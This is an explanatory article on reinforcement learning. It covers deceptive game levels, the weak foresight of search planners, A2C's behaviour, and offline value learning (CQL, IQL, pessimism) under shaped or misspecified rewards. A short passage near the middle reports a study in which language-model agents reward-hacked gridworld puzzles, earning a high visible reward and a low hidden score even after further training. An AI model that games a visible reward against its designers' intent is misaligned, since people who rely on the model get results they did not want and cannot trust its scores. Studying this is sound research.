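A smoothness trap surrounds the best route with bad ones, so a program that samples only a few sequences of moves estimates a low value for that whole direction. Adding side doors to the corridor turned the fork into a smoothness trap.

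A generality trap relies on a rule that holds for a while and then fails. In WaferThinMints, each mint is worth a point, but the tenth kills the player. A program that simulates its next move can foresee the death, but one that has learned that mints are good may still eat the tenth.

The categories overlap. Anderson's doctoral thesis, *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (2020), which retests many of these programs, lists the game Invest under both greed and smoothness.

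### Which programs took the better route

For each level, Anderson and colleagues defined a "rational path", usually a minimum score that a player can reach only by avoiding the trap. Each program played each level ten times, which gives 360 runs per level:

| Level | Rational path | Runs that took it |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Take the road with more coins | 116 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | Win with at least 5 points while piranhas give chase | 79 |
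| DeceptiCoins 3 | Win with at least 10 points before piranhas block the exit | 138 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | Get past the spiders to the 10-point exit | 4 |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | Collect the coins beyond the spiders and return | 13 |
| SisterSaviour | Rescue three hostages, then defeat the scorpion | 14 |
| Butterflies | Win with more than 30 points | 158 |
| Flower | Score at least 30 | 133 |
| Invest | Invest some points without going into debt | 124 |
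| WaferThinMints 1 | Eat exactly nine mints | 235 |
| WaferThinMints 2 | Eat exactly nine mints, then leave by the exit | 48 |

No program took the rational path on more than eight of the 11 levels, even once. The hardest levels required the player to accept danger or a smaller reward first. In SisterSaviour, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns 1, but only a player who has rescued all three can defeat the scorpion. (The 2018 paper values the scorpion at 14 points, which makes its own target score of 20 unreachable. The thesis gives 17, which fits.)

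Success on one level is weak evidence of foresight. A program called Greedy Search took the better path in DeceptiCoins 1 in all ten runs, but ranked 33rd of 36 overall.

The two WaferThinMints levels differ mainly in that the second has an exit. Adding the exit cut the number of programs that ever took the rational path from 26 to 8, apparently because the others favored an immediate win. The competition ranks programs by wins first and uses points only to break ties, so a program that left early did what its designers wanted, even though it missed the higher score.

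Anderson and colleagues then ran 25 of the programs 20 times per level and sorted them by algorithm. The three programs they classed simply as MCTS took the better road in DeceptiCoins 1 in only 6 of 60 runs, but reached the target in Flower in 38 of 60. Genetic algorithms, which improve action sequences by mutation and selection, seemed to do better than most on DeceptiZelda, but this is based on 11 successes in 200 runs, all from two of the five genetic programs.

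The Invest results also changed sharply between the two experiments. IceLab, the top-ranked program, succeeded in 10 of 10 runs in the first experiment and 2 of 20 in the second. A best-first search fell from 10 of 10 to 0 of 20. The paper does not explain the change, so its figures for individual programs on Invest are unreliable.

### A learner plays the same games

Bontrager and colleagues used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains a policy and a value function together. It shifts the policy towards actions that turn out better than the value function predicted. A2C has no simulator and chooses its moves from screen pixels. The researchers trained five copies, each from a different random seed and for five million frames.

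The natural comparison is with the framework's basic MCTS agent. Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing*, describe it as looking ten steps ahead and valuing a position by whether the game is won and by the score. Every program played each game about 150 times. The average scores were:

| Game | Basic MCTS | A2C | Best of the six planners |
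|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 2.0 | 3.79 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Invest | 3.5 | 69.6 | 190.12 |
| Flower | 392.73 | 228.86 | 604.99 |
| WaferThinMints | 5.73 | −6.21 | 8.75 |

A2C did much better than basic MCTS in Invest and on the two smaller DeceptiCoins maps, but worse in Flower and WaferThinMints. At least one planner matched or beat A2C in every row.

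**DeceptiCoins.** These levels differ from those of 2018. All three offer the same choice between two roads, on increasingly large maps without piranhas, and a wall closes behind the player after the choice. The MCTS agent almost always took the near road, which is worth 2 points. Ten random moves on an open grid end about three cells from the start, so most simulations would not get far along the other road.

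A2C needs to take the better road by chance a few times during training. Its value estimates then propagate the reward from the later coins back to the start, as bootstrapping did in the corridor. Learning took several times longer on the second map than on the first. On the third, the agent started next to the near road and almost always wandered into it, so it ended up scoring only 2 points. Like the learner whose records lacked the corridor's final reward, it had too little experience of the larger reward to learn from.

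In **Invest**, the player collects coins worth one point each and can give points to three bankers. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps, the red takes 7 and returns 15 after 60, and the blue takes 5 and returns 10 after 90. A ten-step search reaches the payment but not the return, so investing looks like a pure loss.

At the start of training, A2C ran into all three bankers by chance and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid the immediate losses and stopped using the blue banker, which had the longest delay, then the red, and finally the green, which had the shortest. Later it learned to use the green banker again by investing, running to a far corner, waiting until the banker reappeared, and running back to reinvest. All five copies did this, though they used different corners.

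The corner had no effect on the payout, and standing beside the banker would have been faster. But the walk took about as long as the delay, so the agent's position indicated when the reward was due. Bontrager and colleagues compare this with B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed rituals when a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

Some of the avoidance may have been correct for the discounted return that A2C maximised. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, the blue banker's 10 points are worth 4.05 at the time of investing, less than the 5 invested. The same calculation gives a gain of 1.21 from the red banker and 0.70 from the green, so ignoring the red one was still a mistake.

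In **Flower**, the player collects flowers that are worth nothing as seeds and up to 10 points when fully grown. A new flower starts to grow after the player picks one. Early in training, A2C moved clumsily, so the flowers had time to grow. As it learned an efficient circuit, it picked them younger and its score fell. A2C learns from recent play and then discards it, so by this stage it no longer had the slower, higher-scoring rounds to learn from.

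The MCTS agent's higher score is weak evidence that it planned to wait. In Anderson's later tests, a player that moved at random averaged 332 points in Flower, against 386 for basic MCTS, so random play would account for most of the MCTS score. Random play would also have beaten the trained A2C agent if the two sets of tests are comparable. That seems likely, because three planners that appear in both scored within 2% of their earlier averages. Bontrager and colleagues also suspected that some planners did well because they were bad at collecting flowers.

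In **WaferThinMints**, eating the tenth mint loses the game and 20 points, and a waiter drops more mints at random. A planner can detect the loss one step ahead by simulating eating the tenth mint. A2C has to learn that whether a mint is good or bad depends on a small bar showing how full its character is. It quickly ate the mints that were there at the start, then avoided the rest until it was trapped. Its average score of −6.21 means that it died in more than half of its games. Its training had not settled after five million frames, so it might have done better with a longer run.

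### An uneven contest

Bontrager and colleagues call their comparison of the planners with A2C one of apples and oranges. The planners had a perfect model but no training, and only 40 milliseconds to choose each move, or one minute in total for a 1,500-step game of Invest. A2C trained on millions of frames but had no model and could not look ahead during play. A difference in score could therefore come from the information, the computing time or the method. The 150 test games per level also came from only five trained copies of A2C, too few to show how much results vary between training runs.

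A2C is also not an offline value learner, because it gathered its own experience. On the largest DeceptiCoins map, its early choices kept it from seeing the better reward. A fixed set of replay data might or might not contain that reward, regardless of the learner's choices. Separating the effect of the data from that of the method requires giving search and value learning the same records, as some later studies do.

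The misleading points in these games were part of the real score, not additions to a separate task reward. An agent that maximised the total score would have done what Bontrager and colleagues wanted. A2C's success in Invest is therefore not evidence that learned values resist a misspecified reward, such as the nook's at $b = 1$.

### Later tests

One response to the traps was to give the planner a second goal. The ensemble systems that Anderson and colleagues tested in 2019 run several searches and choose among the actions they suggest. One version combines a search for wins and points with a search that favours places the player has rarely visited, and takes the action with the higher value. Both searches use OLETS, a relative of MCTS. This version won 59 of 150 games of SisterSaviour, while OLETS alone won one. In Invest, where every standard agent averaged 5 points or less, the best ensemble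 averaged 123.

The exploration value is itself a bonus, and it misled the agent in other games. In Plaque Attack, which has large maps, the win rate fell from 96% with OLETS alone to 30% with the ensemble. The agent spent so long exploring that it ran out of time for its objectives.

More computing time did not have the same effect. Anderson doubled OLETS's time to 80 milliseconds a move, and its average in Invest still did not rise above 5. The standard version of OLETS looks only five steps ahead, so the extra time probably gave it more samples of those five steps, still far short of the payout at 30 steps.

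Anderson's tests also show why win rates are a poor measure here. Flower cannot be lost, so every program won every game, though average scores ranged from 252 to 498. In a later test of language models, *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 118 games from the framework, using text descriptions of the screen. It won all its games of Flower and DeceptiZelda, 60% of those in DeceptiCoins and none in Invest. But DeceptiZelda's safe, low-scoring exit also counts as a win, so the win rate doesn't show whether the model avoided the trap.

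The same study tested newer models on six other games, none from the deceptive set. Gemini 3 Flash won 96% of its games of Escape, a maze game, and 68% of its Sokoban games, while basic MCTS won 0% and 40%. The planners of 2018 and 2019 are therefore a weak baseline for current systems. None of these later studies ran a planner with learned leaf values, such as MuZero, on the deceptive games, although that would most directly test whether such values overcome a short horizon.

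Bontrager and colleagues likened Flower to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The more recent *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) turns that test into a text game for language-model agents, with 1 point for eating at any time and 2 for holding out through 20 steps. An agent that discounts future rewards by more than about 3.4% per step would still be right to eat at once.

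*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines misleading early rewards with a misspecified reward. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wants. Without any training on the puzzles, leading models often earned a high visible reward and a low hidden score. Further reinforcement learning, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not correct this. The models could already find a locally rewarding strategy, and they settled on it before they came across the safe one. They did not abandon it when given prompts to explore, a longer history or finer credit for individual actions.

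## Learning values offline from the same rewards

An offline learner can use a good route that another agent found, unlike A2C on the largest DeceptiCoins map. But if the rewards in its replay data include a shaping bonus, the learner adds up the bonus as a planner would.

### Fitted Q iteration

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, studied a standard way of learning Q-values from stored transitions. It starts with an estimate $\hat Q_0$ that is zero everywhere. Pass number $N$ then has three steps:

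1. Take each stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$.
2. Compute a target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q_{N-1}(s', a')$, or just $y = r$ if the episode ended there.
3. Fit a regression model that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$. This model is $\hat Q_N$.

DQN and similar learners use the same targets, but they adjust a neural network slightly after each small batch of sampled transitions. Ernst and colleagues refitted ensembles of decision trees to the whole dataset on every pass. The transitions can come from one long run or many short ones, in any order.

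The first pass learns only immediate rewards. After $N$ passes, the model estimates the best return over $N$ steps. With the seven transitions of the original fork and $b = 0.5$, the prize moves back one step per pass:

| Pass | Where the prize has reached | Right at the fork | Left at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fifth step, worth 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | fourth step, worth 9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | third step, worth 8.1 | 0 | 1.355 |
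| 4 | second step, worth 7.29 | 0 | 1.720 |
| 5 | the fork | 6.561 | 2.048 |
| 20 | the fork | 6.561 | 4.392 |
| No limit | the fork | 6.561 | 5 |

The third row matches the depth-3 search that went left. The learner corrects this mistake because another pass takes only seven more updates here, while another level of exhaustive search doubles the number of paths wherever there are two actions. The user doesn't have to set a search depth in advance, but does have to decide when to stop making passes.

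Ernst and colleagues show that if rewards never exceed $B$ in size and the fits are exact, stopping after $N$ passes lowers the return by at most $2\gamma^N B/(1-\gamma)^2$. For the fork, this bound guarantees the right turn only after 68 passes, although five are enough.

The side doors that slowed UCT don't matter here either. Suppose the data also contain a transition through each door, with a reward of zero. Turning right is still worth 6.561 after five passes, because the target takes the maximum over the next actions, whereas UCT takes an average.

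### One reward has one optimum

At $b = 1$ the learner's final values are 10 for left and 6.561 for right, so it goes left, as an unlimited search does. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes would make it correctly go right, but only by luck, as with searches of those depths.

The agreement extends beyond the fork. The Bellman optimality equation has exactly one solution, because value iteration converges to the same values from any starting guess. Unlimited exhaustive search computes that solution forward from the current state, while value iteration computes it backward from the rewards. Both receive only the sum $R + F$, so replacing a planner with a value learner cannot repair a misspecified reward if the data cover every relevant action and the fits are exact. When learned values do seem to resist a misspecified reward, the cause must be something else, such as missing data, a penalty in the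 learning rule, unfinished training or a change to the reward itself.

When early rewards are misleading, the learner can do far better than search. In the ten-step D-chain, tempting exits make UCT need more than $10^{79}$ simulations, but there are only 20 transitions to learn from. The learner can carry the final reward of 1 back to the start in ten passes over these transitions, or in one pass if it updates them from last to first.

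Offline learning avoids UCT's slow search, but some agent must first reach the end of the chain while collecting the data. An agent that chooses at random gets there about once in 1,024 runs, so a log of 100 such runs has a 9% chance of containing the final reward. If that transition is missing, the learner takes the first exit for 0.9, however many passes it makes over the log.

### Values for actions nobody recorded

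A table can leave unrecorded actions blank, but a neural network produces a value for every action. The maximum in the target then selects the highest value, even if it is a bad estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

One bad guess can reverse the choice at the fork. Suppose the nook has a second action that never appears in the data, and the network estimates its value at 8. At $b = 0.5$, going left is then worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.7$, which is more than 6.561. Any guess above about 6.74 has the same effect. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that interacts with its surroundings can correct such an error by trying the action, but an offline learner cannot.

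The problem is common enough to make standard algorithms fail. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on fixed Atari data collected by a single policy. Widely used algorithms performed poorly, and even those designed for fixed data failed to beat that policy.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)**, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, lowers the estimates for actions that the data do not support. One version minimises

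$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

The last term is the ordinary regression. The logarithm is a soft maximum over all actions, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates, while the term after it raises the estimates for recorded actions. When $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the dataset grows. In many of the paper's tests, CQL's final returns were two to five times those of earlier offline methods.

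The penalty also affects recorded actions that are merely rare. If the learner stores its values in a table, the minimum is at

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the action's share of the data in that state and $\pi$ is the share it would get if the learner chose actions in proportion to $e^Q$. Suppose nine in ten recorded runs at the fork went left. At $b = 0.5$, CQL then prefers left once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.35, even though right is better and the data contain the whole corridor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, describes CQL's general tendency to underestimate values too much. If most of the data went right, the penalty would favour right instead.

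Implementation details also affect results. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that CQL's performance fell by 17% without a function that squashes the policy's actions into a bounded range. CQL scores are therefore hard to compare across papers.

**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** avoids asking for the value of an unrecorded action at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate state value $V(s)$ on recorded actions only, with a lopsided squared error:

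$$L^\tau(u) = \left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u < 0)\right| u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, an error counts nine times as much when $V$ is below the action's value as when it is above. This pulls $V$ towards the better recorded actions. The learner then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error. This averages over random outcomes, so a lucky transition doesn't make an action look better than it is. The final policy imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose $Q$ exceeds $V$.

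At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the plain average over recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best recorded action. The fork with side doors shows how much the setting can matter. If half the data in each cell go through the door and half go ahead, each cell multiplies the value passed back by $\tau$, and turning right is worth $6.561\,\tau^4$:

| τ | Right | Left, b = 0.5 | Choice |
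|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 5 | left |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 5 | left |
| 0.9 | 4.30 | 5 | left |
| 0.95 | 5.34 | 5 | right |
| Approaching 1 | 6.561 | 5 | right |

The first value equals the average return of a simulation that turns right and then acts at random, because both average over the doors. IQL makes the correct choice only when $\tau$ is above 0.934. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking robots and 0.9 for mazes, and note that higher settings make the regression harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also uses 0.7, as a compromise between using the best recorded actions and being misled by noise in a finite sample. So at ordinary settings, a misleading early reward can still lead IQL to the wrong choice, even with the correct reward and complete data.

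Even an imperfect maximum helps a great deal when good runs are scarce. Kostrikov and colleagues built a U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the goal and a dataset of one optimal run and 99 random ones. A method that valued the average behaviour in the data, then improved on it once, produced values that faded to almost nothing far from the goal. IQL at $\tau = 0.95$ came close to the true optimal values. They found the same pattern on standard offline datasets, where the figures are sums of normalised scores:

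| Datasets | One-step method | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (nine) | 684.6 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
| Ant Maze (six) | 125.3 | 303.6 | 378.0 |
| The two large Ant Mazes alone | 0.0 | 30.7 | 87.1 |

Many of the walking datasets contain near-optimal runs, so a single step of policy improvement is enough. The larger Ant Maze datasets contain few or none, so a learner must join pieces of different runs into a route that no single run followed. None of these tests included a misleading bonus. At $b = 1$, with both routes recorded, IQL values the nook at 10 and the corridor at no more than 6.561 for any $\tau$, so it always goes left.

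### Good experience that goes unused

Deep learners often fail to reproduce good behaviour that they have already experienced. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the average return of trained policies with the best 5% of the runs they had generated during training. Those runs were typically two to three times better than the learned policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the policy's average stayed near zero even though training had produced many high-scoring runs. On HalfCheetah, an easy simulated running task, the best runs and the learned policy differed little.

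Part of the gap is luck, since the best 5% of runs in a random environment will beat any policy's average. Berseth therefore also tested deterministic games, where replaying the best recorded action sequence reproduces its score exactly, and still found the gap. In a small version of Breakout, much of the gap came from DQN's random exploratory actions. Without them, the policy came close to its best 5% of runs.

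Adding a bonus for unfamiliar states raised returns but widened the gap, because the agents found better experience and used a smaller share of it. Berseth tested DQN and PPO while they were still collecting data, with four training runs per experiment, so the ratio of two to three may not carry over to CQL or IQL. Still, the results show that a policy can fail even when the data contains a successful run. In the fork, five exact passes always carry the prize's value back to the start, but a neural network trained on thousands of other transitions may never learn that value.

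### When the records carry misleading guidance

Edmondson and Petrick (2025), in *Navigating Errors*, tested how much bad guidance learners can tolerate. They gave agents a bonus for following a particular route to a goal, then reversed its sign at random on a chosen share of steps, so that good moves looked bad and vice versa. Tabular Q-learning and DQN crossed a frozen lake on a grid. PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, which handles continuous movements and learns from replay data) steered a ball through a maze. They trained each algorithm 15 times at each error rate.

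Training became unstable at error rates above 35% for tabular Q-learning, 30% for PPO, 20% for SAC and only 10% for DQN. Even so, only one of 60 DQN agents failed to find a good policy at error rates up to 30%.

Edmondson and Petrick suspect that the replay buffer is the cause. DQN and SAC store each reward with its bonus already added, so they learn from the same wrong bonus repeatedly. Tabular Q-learning and PPO use their experience and then discard it. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the algorithms also differ in other ways, such as DQN using a neural network when tabular Q-learning does not.

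If the sign of the shaping bonus $F$ is wrong with probability $e$, the average bonus is $(1-e)F - eF = (1-2e)F$. This average has the same sign as $F$ when the error rate is below 50%, and it is potential-based if $F$ is. A learner can average out the errors if it keeps drawing new bonuses, but not if it stores a single draw per transition.

Suppose the nook in the fork example has a potential of 5 and each transition is recorded once. Entering the nook yields 4.5 and each step there yields −0.5, so going left is correctly worth 0. If the stored reward for staying has the wrong sign, the nook appears to yield 0.5 per step. Going left then appears to be worth $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$, and the learner goes left. The sign error has turned a bonus designed to be harmless into a misspecified reward in the data. Edmondson and Petrick suggest recalculating the bonus at every update, but they did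 not test this. It would help against random errors, but not if the formula itself is wrong.

Data can also mislead a learner when every reward in them is correct. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, studied logs from demonstrators who reacted to something the log does not show. In their example, a robot crosses a slippery hallway and can be stable or unstable. One demonstrator senses the step size needed to regain balance and always takes it. Another always takes the wrong one. Estimating the value of each condition from their logs gives very different answers:

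| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| True optimum for a robot that cannot sense the right step | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Log of the skilled demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Log of the unskilled demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Upper bound from both logs | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Stability looks worthless in the skilled demonstrator's log and harmful in the unskilled demonstrator's. More data of the same kind would not help, because the logs don't record why the demonstrator chose each step.

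Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound instead. With $P(a \mid s)$ for the share of the log in which the demonstrator took action $a$, and $r_{\max}$ for the largest possible reward, the bound is

$$\bar V(s) = \max_a \Big[P(a \mid s)\big(\tilde R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,\bar V(s')\big) + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\big(r_{\max} + \max_{s'} \bar V(s')\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde R$ and the expectation come from the log. Whenever the demonstrator did something else, the formula assumes the best possible outcome for action $a$. With several logs, the method takes the lowest bound for each state. In the hallway, the resulting values are too high, but stability is again worth 0.5 more than instability, as it should be.

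Li and colleagues used these bounds as potentials for a new agent that learned by interaction. They tested it in grid worlds where wind can blow the agent into lava. One demonstrator could sense the wind and took a risky route only when the air was still. The log recorded the successful crossings but not the reason for them. Potentials from the logged values slowed the new agent's learning, while the upper bounds helped it find the safe route quickly. In an empty grid with no lava, the potentials performed about equally well.

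The new agent could recover from bad potentials because a potential leaves the best policy unchanged and the agent could test the risky route itself. An offline learner that acted directly on the logged values would have neither protection.

### Replacing the stored reward

Stored transitions allow a more direct remedy. If the data keep the task reward separately, or if the designer can recalculate the bonus and subtract it, one can relabel every transition from

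$$(s, a, R + F, s') \quad\text{to}\quad (s, a, R, s')$$

and learn the values again. In the fork, left falls to 0 and right stays at 6.561, whatever the size of the bonus. Relabelling repairs a misspecified reward because it changes what the learner maximises. It works for planners too, as long as they retrain any reward model or leaf values that still contain the bonus.

*Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to separate data collection from training the final policy. One agent explores with a bonus for unfamiliar states added to the task reward. A second policy then learns offline from all the data, using a method such as IQL and only the task reward. The first agent can explore aggressively because it doesn't need to perform the task well.

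Mark and colleagues found that the novelty bonus stayed large enough to distort behaviour throughout training, although in principle it fades as states become familiar and the exploring agent should eventually recover by itself. For instance, a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits is still 0.1 after 100 visits, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ a steady bonus of that size would make the nook the better choice.

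Retraining improved average performance by 26% when IQL was the underlying method and by 14% with a variant of CQL. On two movement tasks with rare rewards, it improved a method that starts without prior data by 165%. Removing the bonus may not account for all of the gain. The second policy is also trained from scratch, so it doesn't carry over bias from early training data, and in some cases it trains more often on the rare successful transitions.

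The exploration bonus helped collect data but did harm when included in the final values. In one small example, the demonstrations led over a wall to reach a goal. IQL without a bonus kept to the demonstrated area, but with a bonus for rarely visited states it found a way under the wall. A flat bonus in the nook would instead narrow the data, because an agent that has learned to go left at $b = 1$ stops adding transitions from the corridor. If it never reached the prize before then, relabelling leaves both directions at zero, so the learned values don't favour turning right.

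## How pessimism and data coverage can offset a wrong reward

Gaps in the replay data can also help a learner. In the cases so far they only did harm, because a learner cannot value a prize that is missing from its data. But if the data show how to reach the prize and not how to keep collecting the bonus, a learner that assumes the worst about anything missing may reject the bonus, even though the shaped reward favours it.

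In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of protection is common. They trained standard offline learners after replacing the stored rewards with zeros, random values or the negated task reward. On many popular datasets, the policies still did well at the task, and some beat policies trained on the task reward. They call the cause a survival instinct. Pessimism keeps the learner within the behaviour its data contain, and in many datasets nearly all of that behaviour is good.

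### Logs that stop early

The usual purpose of pessimism is to cope with thin data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains it with a simple choice among several options. An option with only a few samples may look best by luck, and a learner that trusts the averages will pick it over one that has proved good many times. Lowering each estimate by its uncertainty avoids this. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, builds the reduction into the Bellman update:

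$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,\hat V(s') - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The penalty $\Gamma$ grows as the data get sparser. Li and colleagues use $\beta/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$. They assign a preset minimum value to any action with no records.

To see how this can offset a wrong reward, replace the nook in the fork with an endless row of distinct cells that each pay a bonus of 1. Under the shaped reward, left is worth 10 and right is worth 6.561, so the reward is misspecified. Suppose the logs follow the corridor to its prize, but every logged run to the left stops after three cells. The learner's value for left is then

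$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729\,v = 2.71 + 0.729\,v$$

where $v$ is its estimate for going on from the third cell. A neural network that generalises from the first three cells could easily guess 10, which makes left worth 10. A pessimistic learner that knows rewards are never negative sets $v$ to zero. It values left at 2.71 and goes right.

The learner avoids the wrong route, on the left, as long as the logs cover ten or fewer cells there. With eleven, going left is worth 6.862 and the learner chooses it. These totals match those of a depth-limited search of the nook at $b = 1$, but that search stops at the same depth on both routes, whereas here only the left route is cut short.

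If the data contain the rewarded loop, as in the original nook with its transition for staying, nothing cuts off the sum of rewards. Left is then worth 10, and pessimism about missing actions doesn't help. A penalty on rare actions also does little. With $\beta = 1$ and 100 copies of every transition, each step loses 0.1, so left falls to 9 and right to 6.15. The learner would switch to right only if the nook's transitions appeared six times or fewer.

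How pessimistic the learner must be depends on the reward. Suppose the stored reward is the task reward with its sign flipped, so the row gives no reward and the corridor ends in −10. Going right is now worth −6.561. A learner that assumes a value of zero beyond the third cell goes left, but one that assumes anything below −9 still goes right, because $0.729 \times (-9) = -6.561$. With enough pessimism, the learner reaches the prize even though the reward penalizes doing so, because the corridor is the only route that the data cover to its end.

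### A constrained problem in disguise

Li and colleagues turn this into a general result. Write $\tilde R$ for the reward in the data and $R$ for the task reward, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which action $a$ occurs in state $s$. Define a cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ that is 1 if $\mu(s,a) = 0$ and 0 otherwise. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_\mu}(\pi) \le 0$$

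In words, the problem is to collect as much of the given reward as possible without ever taking a step that is absent from the data. By their Proposition 1, a sufficiently pessimistic offline learner approximately solves this problem, even though its algorithm does not explicitly include the constraint. The learned policy's return under $\tilde R$ is within a small error $\iota$ of the best return the constraint allows, and the expected discounted number of steps it takes outside the data is also at most $\iota$. The error shrinks with more pessimism and more data.

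The proof relies on pessimistic learners doing nearly as well as any policy the data cover. This holds under every reward that agrees with $\tilde R$ on the data and does not fall below some limit elsewhere. One such reward is $\tilde R - \lambda c_\mu$, which subtracts $\lambda$ for each step outside the data. If an episode has $H$ steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1, two policies' totals under $\tilde R$ can differ by at most $2H$. A penalty of $2H + 1$ therefore outweighs anything the agent could gain by leaving the data.

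Staying inside the data helps only if the data are good. Li and colleagues call a dataset $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem falls at most about $\epsilon$ short of the best task return. Theorem 1 combines the two parts. For the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$,

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le \epsilon + O(\iota)$$

The theorem also bounds the chance that the agent ever leaves the data and assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does. An offline learner can thus succeed either because the reward is right or because the data are positively biased.

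This argument depends heavily on the definition of positive bias, which comes close to assuming that the behaviour within the data that scores highest under the wrong reward is good. It therefore matters when that assumption holds, and Li and colleagues prove that it does in three cases.

If $\tilde R$ differs from $R$ by a potential-based bonus, the guarantee holds for any data, because the bonus preserves the ranking of policies. If the bonus is off by at most $\epsilon_1$ on each recorded transition, the error lowers task return by at most $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. For an error of 0.1, this bound is 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Errors on transitions outside the data don't affect the bound.

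It also holds if the best policy collected all the data, since staying inside the data then means copying that policy. The third case, length bias, can hold even when the data comes from poor policies. It requires that longer recorded runs come closer to the best return. Recordings often have this property because people stop a robot that is about to break something or give up on a run that has missed its goal.

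In a five-by-five grid world that isolates the effect, an agent must reach a key and avoid lava within 20 steps. The data consist of 100 identical runs to the key and 400 identical runs into the lava, where recording stopped. An imitator that copies the most common action walks into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI scores 0.92, the best possible return, whether it uses the task reward or any of the three wrong rewards. It avoids the lava because it assigns a very low value to the point where the lava runs stop, and only the runs to the key continue to the end of the episode.

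Data can also bias the learner towards the wrong behaviour. If the logs contain the whole nook but only the first three steps of the corridor, relabelling the rewards still gives the learner no reason to go right, and pessimism about the unseen end can make it avoid the corridor. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a new reward cannot easily correct social biases in data.

### Sixteen thousand agents

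For the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic and judge each candidate policy by an unfavourable value function that still fits the data. CQL lowers the values of actions the data does not support, and IQL learns only from recorded actions. The decision transformer imitates recorded behaviour given a requested return and has no pessimism setting.

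The first tests used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and three of its simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. A "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained agent, and a "medium-replay" dataset is what such an agent stored while it was learning. ATAC's average scores over ten training runs, next to those of plain imitation, were:

| Dataset | Imitation | Task reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
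|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

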